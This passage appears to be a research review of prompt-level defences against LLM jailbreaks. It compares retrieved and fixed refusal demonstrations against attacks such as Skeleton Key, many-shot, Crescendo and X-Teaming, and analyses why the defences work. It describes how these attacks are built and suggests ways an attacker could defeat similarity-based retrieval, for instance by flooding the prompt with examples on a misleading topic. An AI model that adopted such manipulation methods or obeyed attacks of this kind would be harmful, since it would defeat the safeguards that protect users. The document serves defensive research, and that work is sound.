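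The method is weakest on Qwen. It removed 80% of Skeleton Key's successes on Llama and 72% on Mistral, but only 24% on Qwen. The other defences did worse there. The self-reminder left Skeleton Key's success rate on Qwen at 42.9%, and In-Context Defense raised it to 48.0%. With retrieval, PAIR's success rate on Qwen was 19.2%, one point lower than with In-Context Defense. Demonstrations do affect Qwen, since GCG-T's success rate fell from 36.8% to 1.8%. Chen, Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also list Qwen's ReNeLLM result as 21% in another table, for what appears to be the same setting. Using that table's figures, the average for ReNeLLM would be 12% instead of 9.7%.

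### The 50-shot attack

The in-context attack is the closest of the seven to many-shot manipulation. It has the same structure of false turns, and each false reply opens with the same promise of step-by-step instructions. These are the success rates by model:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 32.8 | 69.0 | 45.4 |
| Self-reminder | 9.8 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 21.3 |
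| In-Context Defense | 14.5 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Retrieval | 0.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |

This is a far larger effect than Anil and colleagues got from twenty refusals before 205 hostile examples. Four refusals against 50 examples is a slightly lower ratio than twenty against 205, so the number of refusals can't account for the difference. The models also differ, and the attack is a quarter as long. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested only one attack length, so their result can't show whether retrieval makes the attack's effectiveness grow more slowly with length or only delays that growth.

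The written instruction around the examples is another likely reason. Anil and colleagues found that written warnings worked much better than refusals on Claude 2.0, and Safety Context Retrieval uses both. Chen, Wei and colleagues did not test their instruction alone, or with fixed or randomly chosen refusals inside it. The table therefore compares their instruction plus retrieved examples with a differently worded instruction and with examples that have no instruction.

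A rough calculation indicates how much this matters. On the 50-shot attack, 47% of the attack's successes remained with the self-reminder and 45% with In-Context Defense. If the two worked independently, about 21% would remain when they were used together, giving an attack success rate of 9.5%. The measured rate with retrieval was 7.4%. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the measured rate on every other attack except Skeleton Key, where it predicts 30.2% and the measured rate was 20.4%.

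Assuming independence probably overstates what examples add to an instruction, since Wang and colleagues found that they often add little and can weaken it. The benefit of retrieval may therefore be larger than these differences suggest. Still, Skeleton Key is the only attack for which the table gives good reason to think that choosing the examples, rather than just including some, made a large difference.

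The store also seems to have held no many-shot prompts. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe adding attack-specific entries only for the three newly discovered attacks, so for the 50-shot attack the selector could retrieve only refusals of plain requests. Any benefit from retrieval against that attack came from matching the topic.

### What similarity captures

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, use in a related defence:

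sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two vectors, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have many dimensions without clear labels, but a simplified one might have just two, the first reflecting a text's form and the second its topic. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), a stored entry with the same form and an unrelated topic, (1, 0), scores 0.6. An entry with the same topic in plain wording, (0, 1), scores 0.8. An entry that shares much of both, (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.96 and ranks first. The balance between form and topic depends on how much of the text each takes up. A Skeleton Key prompt is mostly a standard preamble, so its form should dominate, while a plain one-line request has little except a topic.

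The retrieval tests fit this. A handful of Skeleton Key entries stood out among 50,000 others because they share the preamble. ReNeLLM comes in several versions, and for a query formatted as a LaTeX table, Chen, Wei and colleagues show retrieved examples that are also LaTeX tables. They also credit topic, and suggest that retrieval outperforms a fixed set because it has access to many related refusals. However, they scored only whether an entry came from the right attack. They did not compare same-attack entries on the right topic with same-attack entries on random topics, which would separate the two effects.

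High retrieval accuracy did not guarantee protection. The selector identified the Skeleton Key attack almost perfectly, yet the attack still succeeded a third of the time on Qwen. The selector was less accurate on the translation attack, which failed every time.

Matching on form can fail when an attacker changes the form. In the tests above, the stored and test prompts for each new attack came from the same collection and shared its templates. Xiang and colleagues ran a harder test, using eight other attack methods to produce variants of known jailbreaks with the same underlying strategy but very different wording. Their defence stores a short summary of each attack's strategy, such as assigning the model an amoral personality and telling it to ignore ethical rules. A language model summarises each incoming request in the same way, and the search compares summaries instead of raw texts.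 Another model then reads the five closest matches and judges whether the request is a jailbreak.

With summaries on both sides, 5.7% of the variants got through, and the system wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless requests. When Xiang and colleagues searched by raw text instead and kept the rest of the system the same, these figures rose to 21.6% and 22.1%. The system depends on a capable model to write the summaries. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of the larger Qwen-Plus, 25.9% of attacks got through, and the system wrongly flagged 17.2% of harmless requests.

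Later systems have mostly followed this approach. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) indexes each entry by attack strategy and requested action, so one entry can cover many topics. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) stores rules that describe the wrapper around a harmful request but not its topic, and retrieves at most two rules per request. Both systems use the retrieved material to decide whether to refuse, whereas Safety Context Retrieval shows the answering model examples of refusals. They therefore provide evidence about how to search a store, but only indirect evidence about safety demonstrations.

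How well plain similarity search works also depends on what counts as a match. *SafeHarbor* (2026) used a language model to rate how well retrieved material fitted the intent of each query. By that standard, 78.1% of the top-three results from an ordinary similarity search were irrelevant, compared with 25.8% from a store organised as a hierarchy. Chen, Wei and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for recognising a template, which is a much easier task.

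A defense can filter out irrelevant retrieved material. In Membrane, a language model checks each retrieved entry and discards those that share only wording with the request. Removing this check raised average attack success from 9.1% to 12.7% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 3.5% to 2.6%. A defense can also prepare the model for irrelevant material. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) trains a guard model on deliberately corrupted context.

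### When hostile examples dominate the search

Many-shot manipulation poses a particular problem for similarity search because the final request is a tiny part of the text. If each hostile example takes 100 tokens and the final request takes 20, the request makes up only 0.4% of the input after 50 examples. If the embedding reflected each part of the text in proportion to its length, the search would in effect look for refusals that match the hostile examples and ignore the final request. Real embedding models are not simple averages and may give some parts more weight than others, so the effect could be weaker.

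An attacker could exploit this by filling the context with examples about one subject, such as insults, and ending with a request about another, such as weapons. The selector would then retrieve refusals about insults rather than weapons. Varied examples, which Anil and colleagues found more effective anyway, would produce a vector that mixes many subjects and isn't especially close to any of them.

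The damage is limited because every entry in the store is a refusal. At worst, the defender gets four refusals on the wrong topic, which is about what In-Context Defense provides. Chen, Wei and colleagues do not specify whether they embedded the whole 50-shot conversation or only the last request. If they embedded the whole conversation, their 7.4% is reassuring, but it also suggests that retrieval did not need a close match to the final request. If they embedded only the last request, the result applies to a defender who can reliably find that request. Finding it is easy when the conversation arrives as separate turns, but harder when the attacker writes everything into a single message with invented labels, which still works as an attack.

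The rule for adding new entries causes more trouble because it stores the full text of each attack with a refusal at the end. For Skeleton Key, that means an extra preamble. For a 50-shot attack, each entry would contain 50 harmful requests with compliant answers, about 5,000 tokens at the lengths assumed above. Retrieving four of them would add 200 hostile examples and four refusals to the context. This would probably help the attacker, whether the attack works because of its examples or its length. A defender using this method against many-shot attacks should leave such prompts out of the store or shorten them drastically.

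In principle, strategy summaries avoid the problem. A single sentence could describe the attack as a long series of compliant answers followed by a new request, and that sentence would be no longer for 500 shots than for 50. But the model that writes the summary has to read the attack first, and the attack might steer it too. Xiang and colleagues warn that jailbreak templates can mislead a model that analyses a user's intent. Neither they nor Choi and colleagues include a many-shot attack in their main tests.

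### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Similarity search is also poor at distinguishing intent. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from pairs of requests that differ as little as possible. In one pair, the first request asks for tips on evading taxes without getting caught, and the second asks for tips on reducing taxes by legal planning. Any embedding model would probably place the two close together, so a selector that finds refusals for the first is likely to find them for the second.

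Xiang and colleagues tested a version of their system that skipped the final judgement and flagged every request whose similarity to its closest match in the store exceeded a fixed threshold. False alarms rose from 2.2% to 36.3%, and attack success from 5.7% to 35.4%. The test was severe because some of the harmless requests were deliberately written to look like jailbreaks. Safety Context Retrieval is less prone to mistaking similarity for harm because the answering model still makes the decision, but the only examples that model sees are refusals.

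A store can also include examples of harmless requests. Each entry in Membrane states the conditions for refusing a request and describes similar requests that the system should allow. When Choi and colleagues removed the procedure that learns from such pairs, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on average, while attack success rose by only about three percentage points. *From static to adaptive* (2025) keeps separate banks of attacks and harmless requests. Instead of the text itself, it stores the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads the text.

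A defender could apply the same idea to safety demonstrations by retrieving the closest refusal together with the closest harmless request and its helpful answer. However, the helpful answer would be an ordinary task example, and such examples weakened safety instructions in several of the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Mou and colleagues. Nobody has tested whether a closely matched pair would avoid this.

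### When the store has no matching entry

If an attack is new, Safety Context Retrieval still returns the four nearest entries, however distant they are. Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may perform poorly in this case. Their results on PAIR and TAP give the best indication of how it handles new attacks, because neither had dedicated entries and both produce differently worded prompts each time. Against PAIR, retrieval cut successful attacks by about half and was 5.6 points better than In-Context Defense.

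A selector can exclude poor matches. Xiang and colleagues set a minimum similarity of 0.5, and their system classifies a request without examples when no entry reaches it. In their results, lowering the threshold to 0.4 increased both attack success, to 10.1%, and false alarms, to 6.2%, although they write that a lower threshold reduces attack success while raising false alarms. Attack success also rose at thresholds above 0.5. They acknowledge that the system can't defend against attack strategies missing from its store.

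Choi and colleagues tested whether stored entries for some attacks help against others by leaving one attack at a time out of the store. With entries from five other attacks, their guard let through 13.4% to 46.6% of the omitted attack's attempts on HarmBench, compared with 77% to 94% for the unprotected model. The 46.6% was for an attack that rephrases requests persuasively and leaves few formal traces to match. Entries for one attack therefore do carry over to others when the store describes strategies.

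They then let the guard learn from the new attack as it arrived. By the end of the stream, the persuasion attack's success rate had fallen from 46.6% to 27.0%, and ReNeLLM's from 13.4% to 3.2%. Wrongful refusals became more common in most of these runs. In a version of the test with tool-using AI agents, defending against the persuasion attack raised the wrongful refusal rate from 5.1% to 17.0%.

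The value of retrieval therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices a new attack and adds it to the library. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) call such additions hotfixes in their paper on *Class-RAG*, a retrieval-based content classifier from Meta, and report that performance improves as the library grows. But an attack must be detected before anyone can add it. The memory in the multi-agent framework starts empty and gains a rule only when the system detects a violation, so it has no rule against a new method the first time a user tries it.

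An attacker who knows how the selector works could exploit this gap by rewording a prompt until the nearest entries in the store are irrelevant. Chen, Wei and colleagues did not test this. PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to a model's answers, but not to the store's contents, and the prompts for the three newly discovered attacks came from a fixed collection. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, and all searches used a single embedding model. The results show that retrieval works well against attacks that have not changed since the defender first saw them.

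## One fixed safety demonstration in place of retrieval

Retrieval needs an example store, an embedding model, and someone to notice each new attack and add it to the store. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender needs none of these. Their method, SafeEnd, adds the same short refusal to every prompt, after the user's request. In-Context Defense also uses fixed refusals but puts them before the conversation.

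The refusal, a reply to a question about bypassing security checks, comes from work on repairing models damaged by fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Llama 3 8B then answered 95.5% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. They used a search algorithm to choose one refusal from 256 candidates, and training the damaged model on it for ten passes reduced the rate to zero. The same training reduced Mistral 7B's rate from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning. Four of the same researchers then worked on SafeEnd, which puts the refusal in the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

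### Results against four attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SafeEnd against many-shot jailbreaking and three related attacks. PANDAS is a many-shot attack that adds praise for the compliant replies and adapts the topics of its examples. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. X-Teaming uses a team of AI agents to steer a conversation towards a harmful answer. Each cell gives the percentage of HarmBench requests for which the attack succeeded, first without a defence and then with SafeEnd.

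| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 4.2 | 68.0 → 4.5 | 77.0 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 → 3.5 | 44.0 → 3.8 | 48.8 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 4.5 | 10.5 → 4.7 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 4.2 | 10.8 → 4.5 | 57.0 → 0.0 | 36.4 → 0.0 |

SafeEnd outperformed every other defence in the comparison by a wide margin. On Llama, the many-shot attack still succeeded in 55.0% of attempts against In-Context Defense with ten refusals. It succeeded in 28.0% against MTSA and 25.0% against MUSE, both of which retrain the model. Results on AdvBench follow the same pattern, and there SafeEnd cut Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o from 100% to zero. SafeEnd also adds very little delay and hardly changes how the model handles harmless requests.

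The many-shot rates under SafeEnd all lie between 3.5% and 4.5%, although the undefended rates differ by a factor of six. This looks like a floor, which may come from a few requests that the judge, Llama Guard 3, tends to mark as harmful. The rates for Crescendo and X-Teaming fall to zero on all four models and both collections. SafeEnd therefore works better on these two attacks, which don't depend on a long run of hostile question-and-answer pairs, than on the many-shot attack that motivated it.

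### Longer attacks

With 32 to 256 hostile examples in the prompt, attack success rates under SafeEnd stayed at or below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. If this holds up, a defender can counter longer attacks without adding more tokens to the defense.

The undefended rates for Llama and Qwen appear under two different shot counts, so it is unclear which attack lengths they belong to. The defended rates are also unclear, because 4.2% and 3.5% are given both as the 32-shot results and as the upper limits for the whole range. The main results may simply report the rate at each model's worst attack length under the wrong shot count. If so, the case for SafeEnd would still hold, but the undefended rate on Llama at 32 shots would be unknown.

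The attacks were also short compared with others in this field. Chen, Zhang and colleagues list average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens with SafeEnd in place. Most of the models they list are not in the main results, but GPT-4o is, and its prompts averaged 2,649 tokens. If a prompt of that length held 32 examples, each took about 83 tokens, and 256 examples would take about 21,000. Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues tested up to 128,000 and saw attack success rise sharply near the end of that range. In prompts that long, SafeEnd's refusal would still be right next to the reply, which is a reason for optimism, but the SafeEnd tests don't cover them.

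### The placement test

Chen, Zhang and colleagues moved the same refusal to three positions in the prompt and measured attack success on Llama-3.1-8B. The row without an example comes from their main results.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 86.2 |
| Start of the context | 58.0 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
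| Middle of the attack | 42.5 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| End, after the request | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The refusal lowers attack success by less than six percentage points when placed at the start and by 21 to 24 points in the middle, and it stops nearly all attacks when placed at the end. The benefit at the start could be even smaller for the many-shot attack if the undefended rate was actually measured at 64 shots. The number of refusals matters much less than their position. The ten refusals of In-Context Defense lowered the many-shot rate to 55.0%, only three points below the rate with a single refusal at the start.

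Position also has large effects on ordinary tasks. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same block of five examples to different positions in the prompts of ten open models. Putting the block after the user's question changed more than 30% of the answers in question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. Early positions usually worked best, but the best position varied with the task and model.

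Text after a request can therefore disrupt what a model was about to do. That disruption may be all a defender needs, so the added text might not have to be a refusal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not try anything else in that position, such as a harmless exchange of the same length or a written reminder. The written warnings that worked so well on Claude 2.0 included a short one after the attack, so a plain sentence might work as well as an example.

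### How the original request still gets an answer

SafeEnd ends the prompt with a refusal to answer a question about security checks. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely change, so the model evidently still returns to the user's question, but it isn't obvious why a model continuing from the refusal would do so. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix explains how this works, though the released code should show it.

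The defender might repeat the user's request after the refusal. The refusal would then no longer be at the end, and SafeEnd would be In-Context Defense with the example moved next to the request. The defender might instead write the exchange as plain text inside the user's message. The model could then sometimes respond to the question about security checks instead of the user's own, and a judge would count the resulting refusal as a successful defence. Or the defender might leave the exchange as finished turns and make the model start another reply. Each arrangement would need a different explanation of why the method works.

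### Activation drift

Chen, Zhang and colleagues base their own explanation on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They collected the activations for the last token of harmful and harmless prompts that had no other context. To plot these activations in two dimensions, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The harmful and harmless prompts fell in separate regions of the plot.

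They placed a harmful request on this map with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hostile examples in front of it. With one example, the request stayed in the harmful region, and the model refused it. Each doubling moved the request closer to the harmless region, and with 16 it was entirely inside. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this activation drift and conclude that hostile examples gradually make a harmful request look harmless to the model.

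The drift seems real, but it can't be the only cause of the attack's success. On Qwen, it was complete at 16 examples, yet 78% of attacks with 32 examples still failed, and attack success kept rising up to 256 examples. The researchers did not repeat the measurement with harmless examples or filler text. Kim and colleagues found that such text also weakens refusals, so some of the drift could come from added context of any kind.

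Chen, Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeEnd moves the request back into the harmful region, but they measured drift only without SafeEnd.

### Hostile examples as implicit fine-tuning

To explain the drift, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compare reading hostile examples with training on them. Suppose an attacker could fine-tune the model on N harmful question-and-answer pairs. In simplified form, the result would be

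new weights = old weights − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pair i, the direction in which changing the weights makes that harmful answer less probable. Subtracting it makes the answer more probable, and α sets the size of the step. In a many-shot attack the weights stay the same, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the examples have an equivalent effect for as long as they are in the context.

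They take one part of this argument from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A language model consists of stacked blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Dherin and colleagues proved that removing the context and changing W by the following amount gives the same output:

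ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

- x is the token at which the model is computing, and C is the context.
- A(C, x) is the output of the attention layer with the context, and A(x) is its output without it.
- A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖ is its length.

Suppose W, A(x) and A(C, x) are single numbers rather than matrices and vectors, with W = 2, A(x) = 3 and A(C, x) = 4.5. With the context, the network receives 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, so the changed weight is 2 + 1 = 3. Without the context, the network then also receives 3 × 3 = 9.

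The result is exact, but it holds for any context, including filler text, and for any weights, including those of an untrained model. So it doesn't show that hostile examples change the weights in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues apply the formula token by token and describe the resulting weight changes as a form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure. But Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additive weight changes can be written that way.

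Some evidence suggests a closer link. Dherin and colleagues found that, in models trained on linear regression, a simple statistical task, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples. A follow-up paper, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), leaves analyzing models trained on language to future work.

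The other part comes from Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*. It gives the approximate change in the activations Z of a request x after one small training step on N examples:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η / N) · (∇Z(x)·g₁ + ∇Z(x)·g₂ + … + ∇Z(x)·g_N)

Here ∇Z(x) describes how the activations respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the step size. Sharma and Trivedi use the formula to calculate how training would change the model's activations, then add that change themselves. They don't claim that a model makes this change when it reads examples in a prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues apply the same formula to a model reading a prompt and present it as a proof, but this assumes the equivalence they set out to prove.

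### Why an average does not grow

The factor 1/N makes the activation change an average. If every hostile example contributes a change of 0.5 in the same direction, the average is 0.5 for both 16 and 256 examples. Adding examples would make the change vary less between attacks but wouldn't make it larger, so the formula can't by itself explain why longer attacks succeed more often. The fine-tuning formula has no 1/N factor, so its changes add up.

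Something else has to grow with N, perhaps the step size or the share of attention that goes to the hostile examples rather than the rest of the prompt. Hypothetically, if the rest of the prompt attracted as much attention as 16 examples, the hostile share would be 50% with 16 examples, 80% with 64 and 94% with 256. This growth levels off, which might be compatible with the Llama results, where attack success peaked at 64 shots. Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't include such a term.

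With averaging, SafeEnd should also become much less effective as attacks get longer, because a single refusal would make up 3% of the examples in a 32-shot attack but only 0.4% in a 256-shot attack. The tests show no such decline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues think one refusal can cancel hundreds of hostile examples because safety training ties many kinds of harmful requests to a narrow range of refusals. In their view, one refusal therefore pushes the model strongly in one direction, while hostile examples push it weakly in scattered directions.

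This draws on *Safety at One Shot*, where Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients from refusals lie in a few directions, nearly opposite to those from harmful examples. But they studied changes to the weights, and repeated the training step on their refusal ten times. No measurement shows how strongly a refusal affects a model that reads it once in a prompt. The formula that Chen, Zhang and colleagues give for the defence adds the harmful and safe changes together, with no term for position, so a refusal with such a strong effect should also work at the start of the context, where it achieved very little.

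### What text after the request can change

The formula for the defence has another problem. Chat models are normally decoder-only, which means that they compute each token's activations from only that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request therefore does not change the request's activations. In the formula of Dherin and colleagues, the attention output for the request's tokens is the same with and without the refusal, so ΔW is zero.

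Chen, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the safe change as a change in the request's activations. That would be possible only if the prompt repeated the request after the refusal. Otherwise, the correction has to act at later positions, in the tokens of the refusal and those where the model begins its reply. At these positions, the model can draw on the request, which still looks harmless after the drift, and on the refusal it has just processed.

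The placement results fit this better than the original explanation. A refusal at the start can change the activations of the request, yet it hardly reduced attack success. Nearly all attacks failed when the refusal came at the end, where it can't change those activations unless the request is repeated. The model may be imitating the most recent reply in its context, which would also explain why the method works on Crescendo and X-Teaming. But imitation alone should make the model refuse harmless requests too, and it rarely did. The model must still be using its own judgement of the request, which suggests that the drift had not erased that judgement.

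### Fixed or retrieved examples

Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that one fixed refusal nearly eliminates four different attacks. But Chen, Wei and colleagues, who developed retrieval of refusals, found that their fixed refusals gave only limited protection from the Skeleton Key attack.

These findings are compatible because the experiments hardly overlap. Chen, Wei and colleagues put all their examples before the request and never tried putting them at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not try retrieved examples or test against Skeleton Key. The two studies are most comparable in their many-shot results on Llama-3.1-8B.

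| Example | Position | Source of the result | Undefended | Defended | Successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed refusal | Before | SafeEnd experiments | 63.5 | 58.0 | 91% |
| Ten fixed refusals | Before | SafeEnd experiments | 63.5 | 55.0 | 87% |
| Fixed refusals | Before | Retrieval experiments | 34.5 | 14.5 | 42% |
| Four retrieved refusals with an instruction | Before | Retrieval experiments | 34.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
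| One fixed refusal | After | SafeEnd experiments | 63.5 | 4.2 | 7% |
| Retrieved refusals | After | None | – | – | – |

In-Context Defense left 87% of successful attacks in the second row and 42% in the third, although both rows use the same model. The attacks, the judges and possibly the refusals differed. Because results for the same defense vary this much, the gap between 1% and 7% isn't enough to tell whether retrieval or SafeEnd is better.

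The table shows that a refusal doesn't have to come last to work. Four retrieved refusals nearly eliminated the attack from a position where fixed ones were much less effective. This may be because the retrieved refusals were relevant to the request, or because of the written instruction around them.

SafeEnd's demonstration also resembled the hostile examples it had to counter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked that every harmful question in those examples began with "How can I", and the question in their safety demonstration begins the same way. The shared wording may have helped the refusal work against the many-shot attacks, but it can't explain the results on Crescendo and X-Teaming, which don't use such examples. Hostile examples in other forms, such as half-finished tables or stories, would be a harder test of whether one refusal works against every attack.

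### An experiment that separates relevance from position

Separating the two explanations requires varying relevance and position independently. The basic design has four conditions, in which either a fixed or a retrieved refusal is placed either before the conversation or after the request. Every condition should use one refusal of about the same length, with no written instruction around it and the same method of returning the model to the user's request.

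If only position matters, the fixed and retrieved refusals will both work well after the request and poorly before the conversation. If only relevance matters, the retrieved refusal will work better in both positions. If both matter, a retrieved refusal after the request should work best, and a defender could combine the two methods with little extra effort. Retrieval might also help only before the conversation, because a refusal next to the reply works whatever its topic. An operator who controls the end of the prompt would then have little reason to maintain a store of examples.

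Three more conditions would test the other explanations. Using a randomly chosen refusal from the store would show whether the effect depends on SafeEnd's particular example. Placing a written reminder or a harmless exchange after the request would show whether the added text has to be a refusal. The experimenter should also record activations where the reply begins, with and without the added text, because a correction from the end of the prompt would appear there.

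The attacks need to succeed often enough for differences between defenses to be measurable. If they succeed about 4% of the time, reliably detecting a drop to 2% would take about 1,100 requests per condition, more than twice the size of AdvBench. Longer attacks, up to the 128,000 tokens that Kim and colleagues used, would probably succeed more often and would also cover the lengths missing from the SafeEnd experiments. The test set should include Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, against which fixed refusals have done poorly. It should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a closely matched refusal right before the reply could make a model refuse those as well.

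## The value of one more example against its token cost

SafeEnd adds one refusal to every prompt, and Safety Context Retrieval adds four. A selector could instead weigh the benefit of each additional example against the tokens it uses. We searched for a published method that does this for many-shot defence and found none. Most of the available tools come from research on choosing examples for ordinary tasks, such as sorting customer queries or solving arithmetic problems, and the results may not apply to refusals.

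### Marginal value

Let S be the set of examples already in the prompt, and let F(S) be the strength of the defence with those examples, for instance the percentage of attacks that fail. The marginal value of a further example e is

Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S)

where S ∪ {e} is the set S with e added. If 60% of attacks fail with two refusals in the prompt and 65% fail with three, the third refusal has a marginal value of five percentage points.

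How much an example helps depends on what else is in the prompt. A refusal of a Skeleton Key attack might stop many such attacks when it is the only example, but few additional ones when the prompt already contains a near copy. An example can also have negative value, as when Wang and colleagues added ordinary examples to a task prompt and most models gave fewer safe answers.

### What an example costs

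*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. Each of its safety examples was 100 to 200 tokens long, and a general description of the threat added 88. SafeEnd's sixteen-word exchange is far shorter.

Tokens that a model writes add more time and expense than tokens it reads. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured several defences on everyday conversations and found that delay and energy use rose with the number of output tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence that processes each request several times, increased both by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B. Safety demonstrations lengthen only the input, so they add relatively little time and expense per token.

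Examples also take up context space, which is scarce on some older models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues list a limit of 8,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Ten examples of 200 tokens each would fill a quarter of that.

### Choosing within a token budget

If t(e) is the number of tokens in example e and B is the budget, the selector's task is to

maximise F(S), subject to the sum of t(e) over all e in S being at most B.

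Trying every combination is impractical. A store of just 100 refusals contains 3,921,225 sets of four, and testing each on 100 attacks would take about 392 million answers. A greedy selector instead starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one with the highest marginal value per token, Δ(e | S) / t(e), among those that still fit.

In a hypothetical case, 500 out of 1,000 attacks succeed without a defence, the budget is 220 tokens, and the store holds four refusals. Refusal B stops only attacks that refusal A also stops, and no other two refusals stop the same attack.

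| Refusal | Tokens | Attacks stopped alone | Per token, alone | Per token, after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: role-play | 100 | 160 | 1.60 | – |
| B: role-play | 80 | 120 | 1.50 | 0 |
| C: half-empty table | 120 | 150 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| D: translated request | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The greedy selector picks A, recalculates, and picks C. Together they use the whole budget and stop 310 attacks. A selector that ranked the refusals once, by their value alone, would pick A and B. Those two would stop 160 attacks and leave 40 tokens, too few for C or D.

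Greedy selection can choose a weaker set when examples differ in length. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens, a 10-token refusal stops 20 attacks, and a 100-token refusal stops 150. The selector takes the short one because it stops 2 attacks per token rather than 1.5, and the long one no longer fits. The usual remedy is to compare the greedy set with the best single example that fits the budget and keep whichever stops more attacks.

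### The condition of diminishing returns

Greedy selection comes with a guarantee if F meets two conditions. Adding an example must never weaken the defence, and an example must add no more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. The second condition is submodularity, or diminishing returns.

If all examples have the same length, the budget allows k of them, and returns diminish, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. At each step, adding every member of the best set of k would close the gap in value between the current set and that best set. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each member separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one member closes 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is 32% for four examples and never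 more than 37%. For examples of unequal length, the guarantee falls to about 32% of the best possible improvement, and it holds only if the selector also considers the best single example.

Safety demonstrations may not meet either condition. Some added examples weaken a defence, and the Bayesian formula for refusals implies that returns can rise before they fall. Suppose a long attack has reduced the odds of a safe reply to 1 to 100, and each refusal multiplies the odds by ten. As the selector adds four refusals one at a time, the probability of a safe reply rises from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The first refusal adds 8 percentage points, the second and third add 41 each, and the fourth adds 8.

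A selector that evaluated one refusal at a time might reject the first as too weak, although three together would stop most attacks. The stronger the attack, the more refusals it takes before each new one has much effect. The selector could avoid this problem by evaluating refusals in groups of two or three. It could also rank examples by their effect on the log-odds, which each refusal in this case raises by the same amount. It would still have to convert the result into a probability before determining whether the protection is worth the tokens it uses.

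### When to stop

A budget limits spending but doesn't tell the selector whether to use all of it. A stopping rule can compare the harm that the next example is expected to prevent with the cost of its tokens and of any helpful answers lost. The selector adds the example if

p · Δ · H > c · t + (1 − p) · r · U

- p is the share of requests that are attacks.
- Δ is the fall in the attack success rate.
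- H is the average harm from a successful attack, expressed in money.
- c is the price of an input token, and t is the number of tokens in the example.
- r is the rise in the over-refusal rate, and U is the value of a helpful answer.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are attacks. We use invented prices: each successful attack does $100 of harm, each refusal of a harmless request costs $0.50, and input tokens cost $1 per million. Adding a 100-token example to every request costs $100. If the example lowers the attack success rate by 20 percentage points, it prevents 200 successful attacks, or $20,000 of harm. If it also causes one extra refusal per 1,000 harmless requests, those refusals cost about $500, and the example is still clearly worthwhile.

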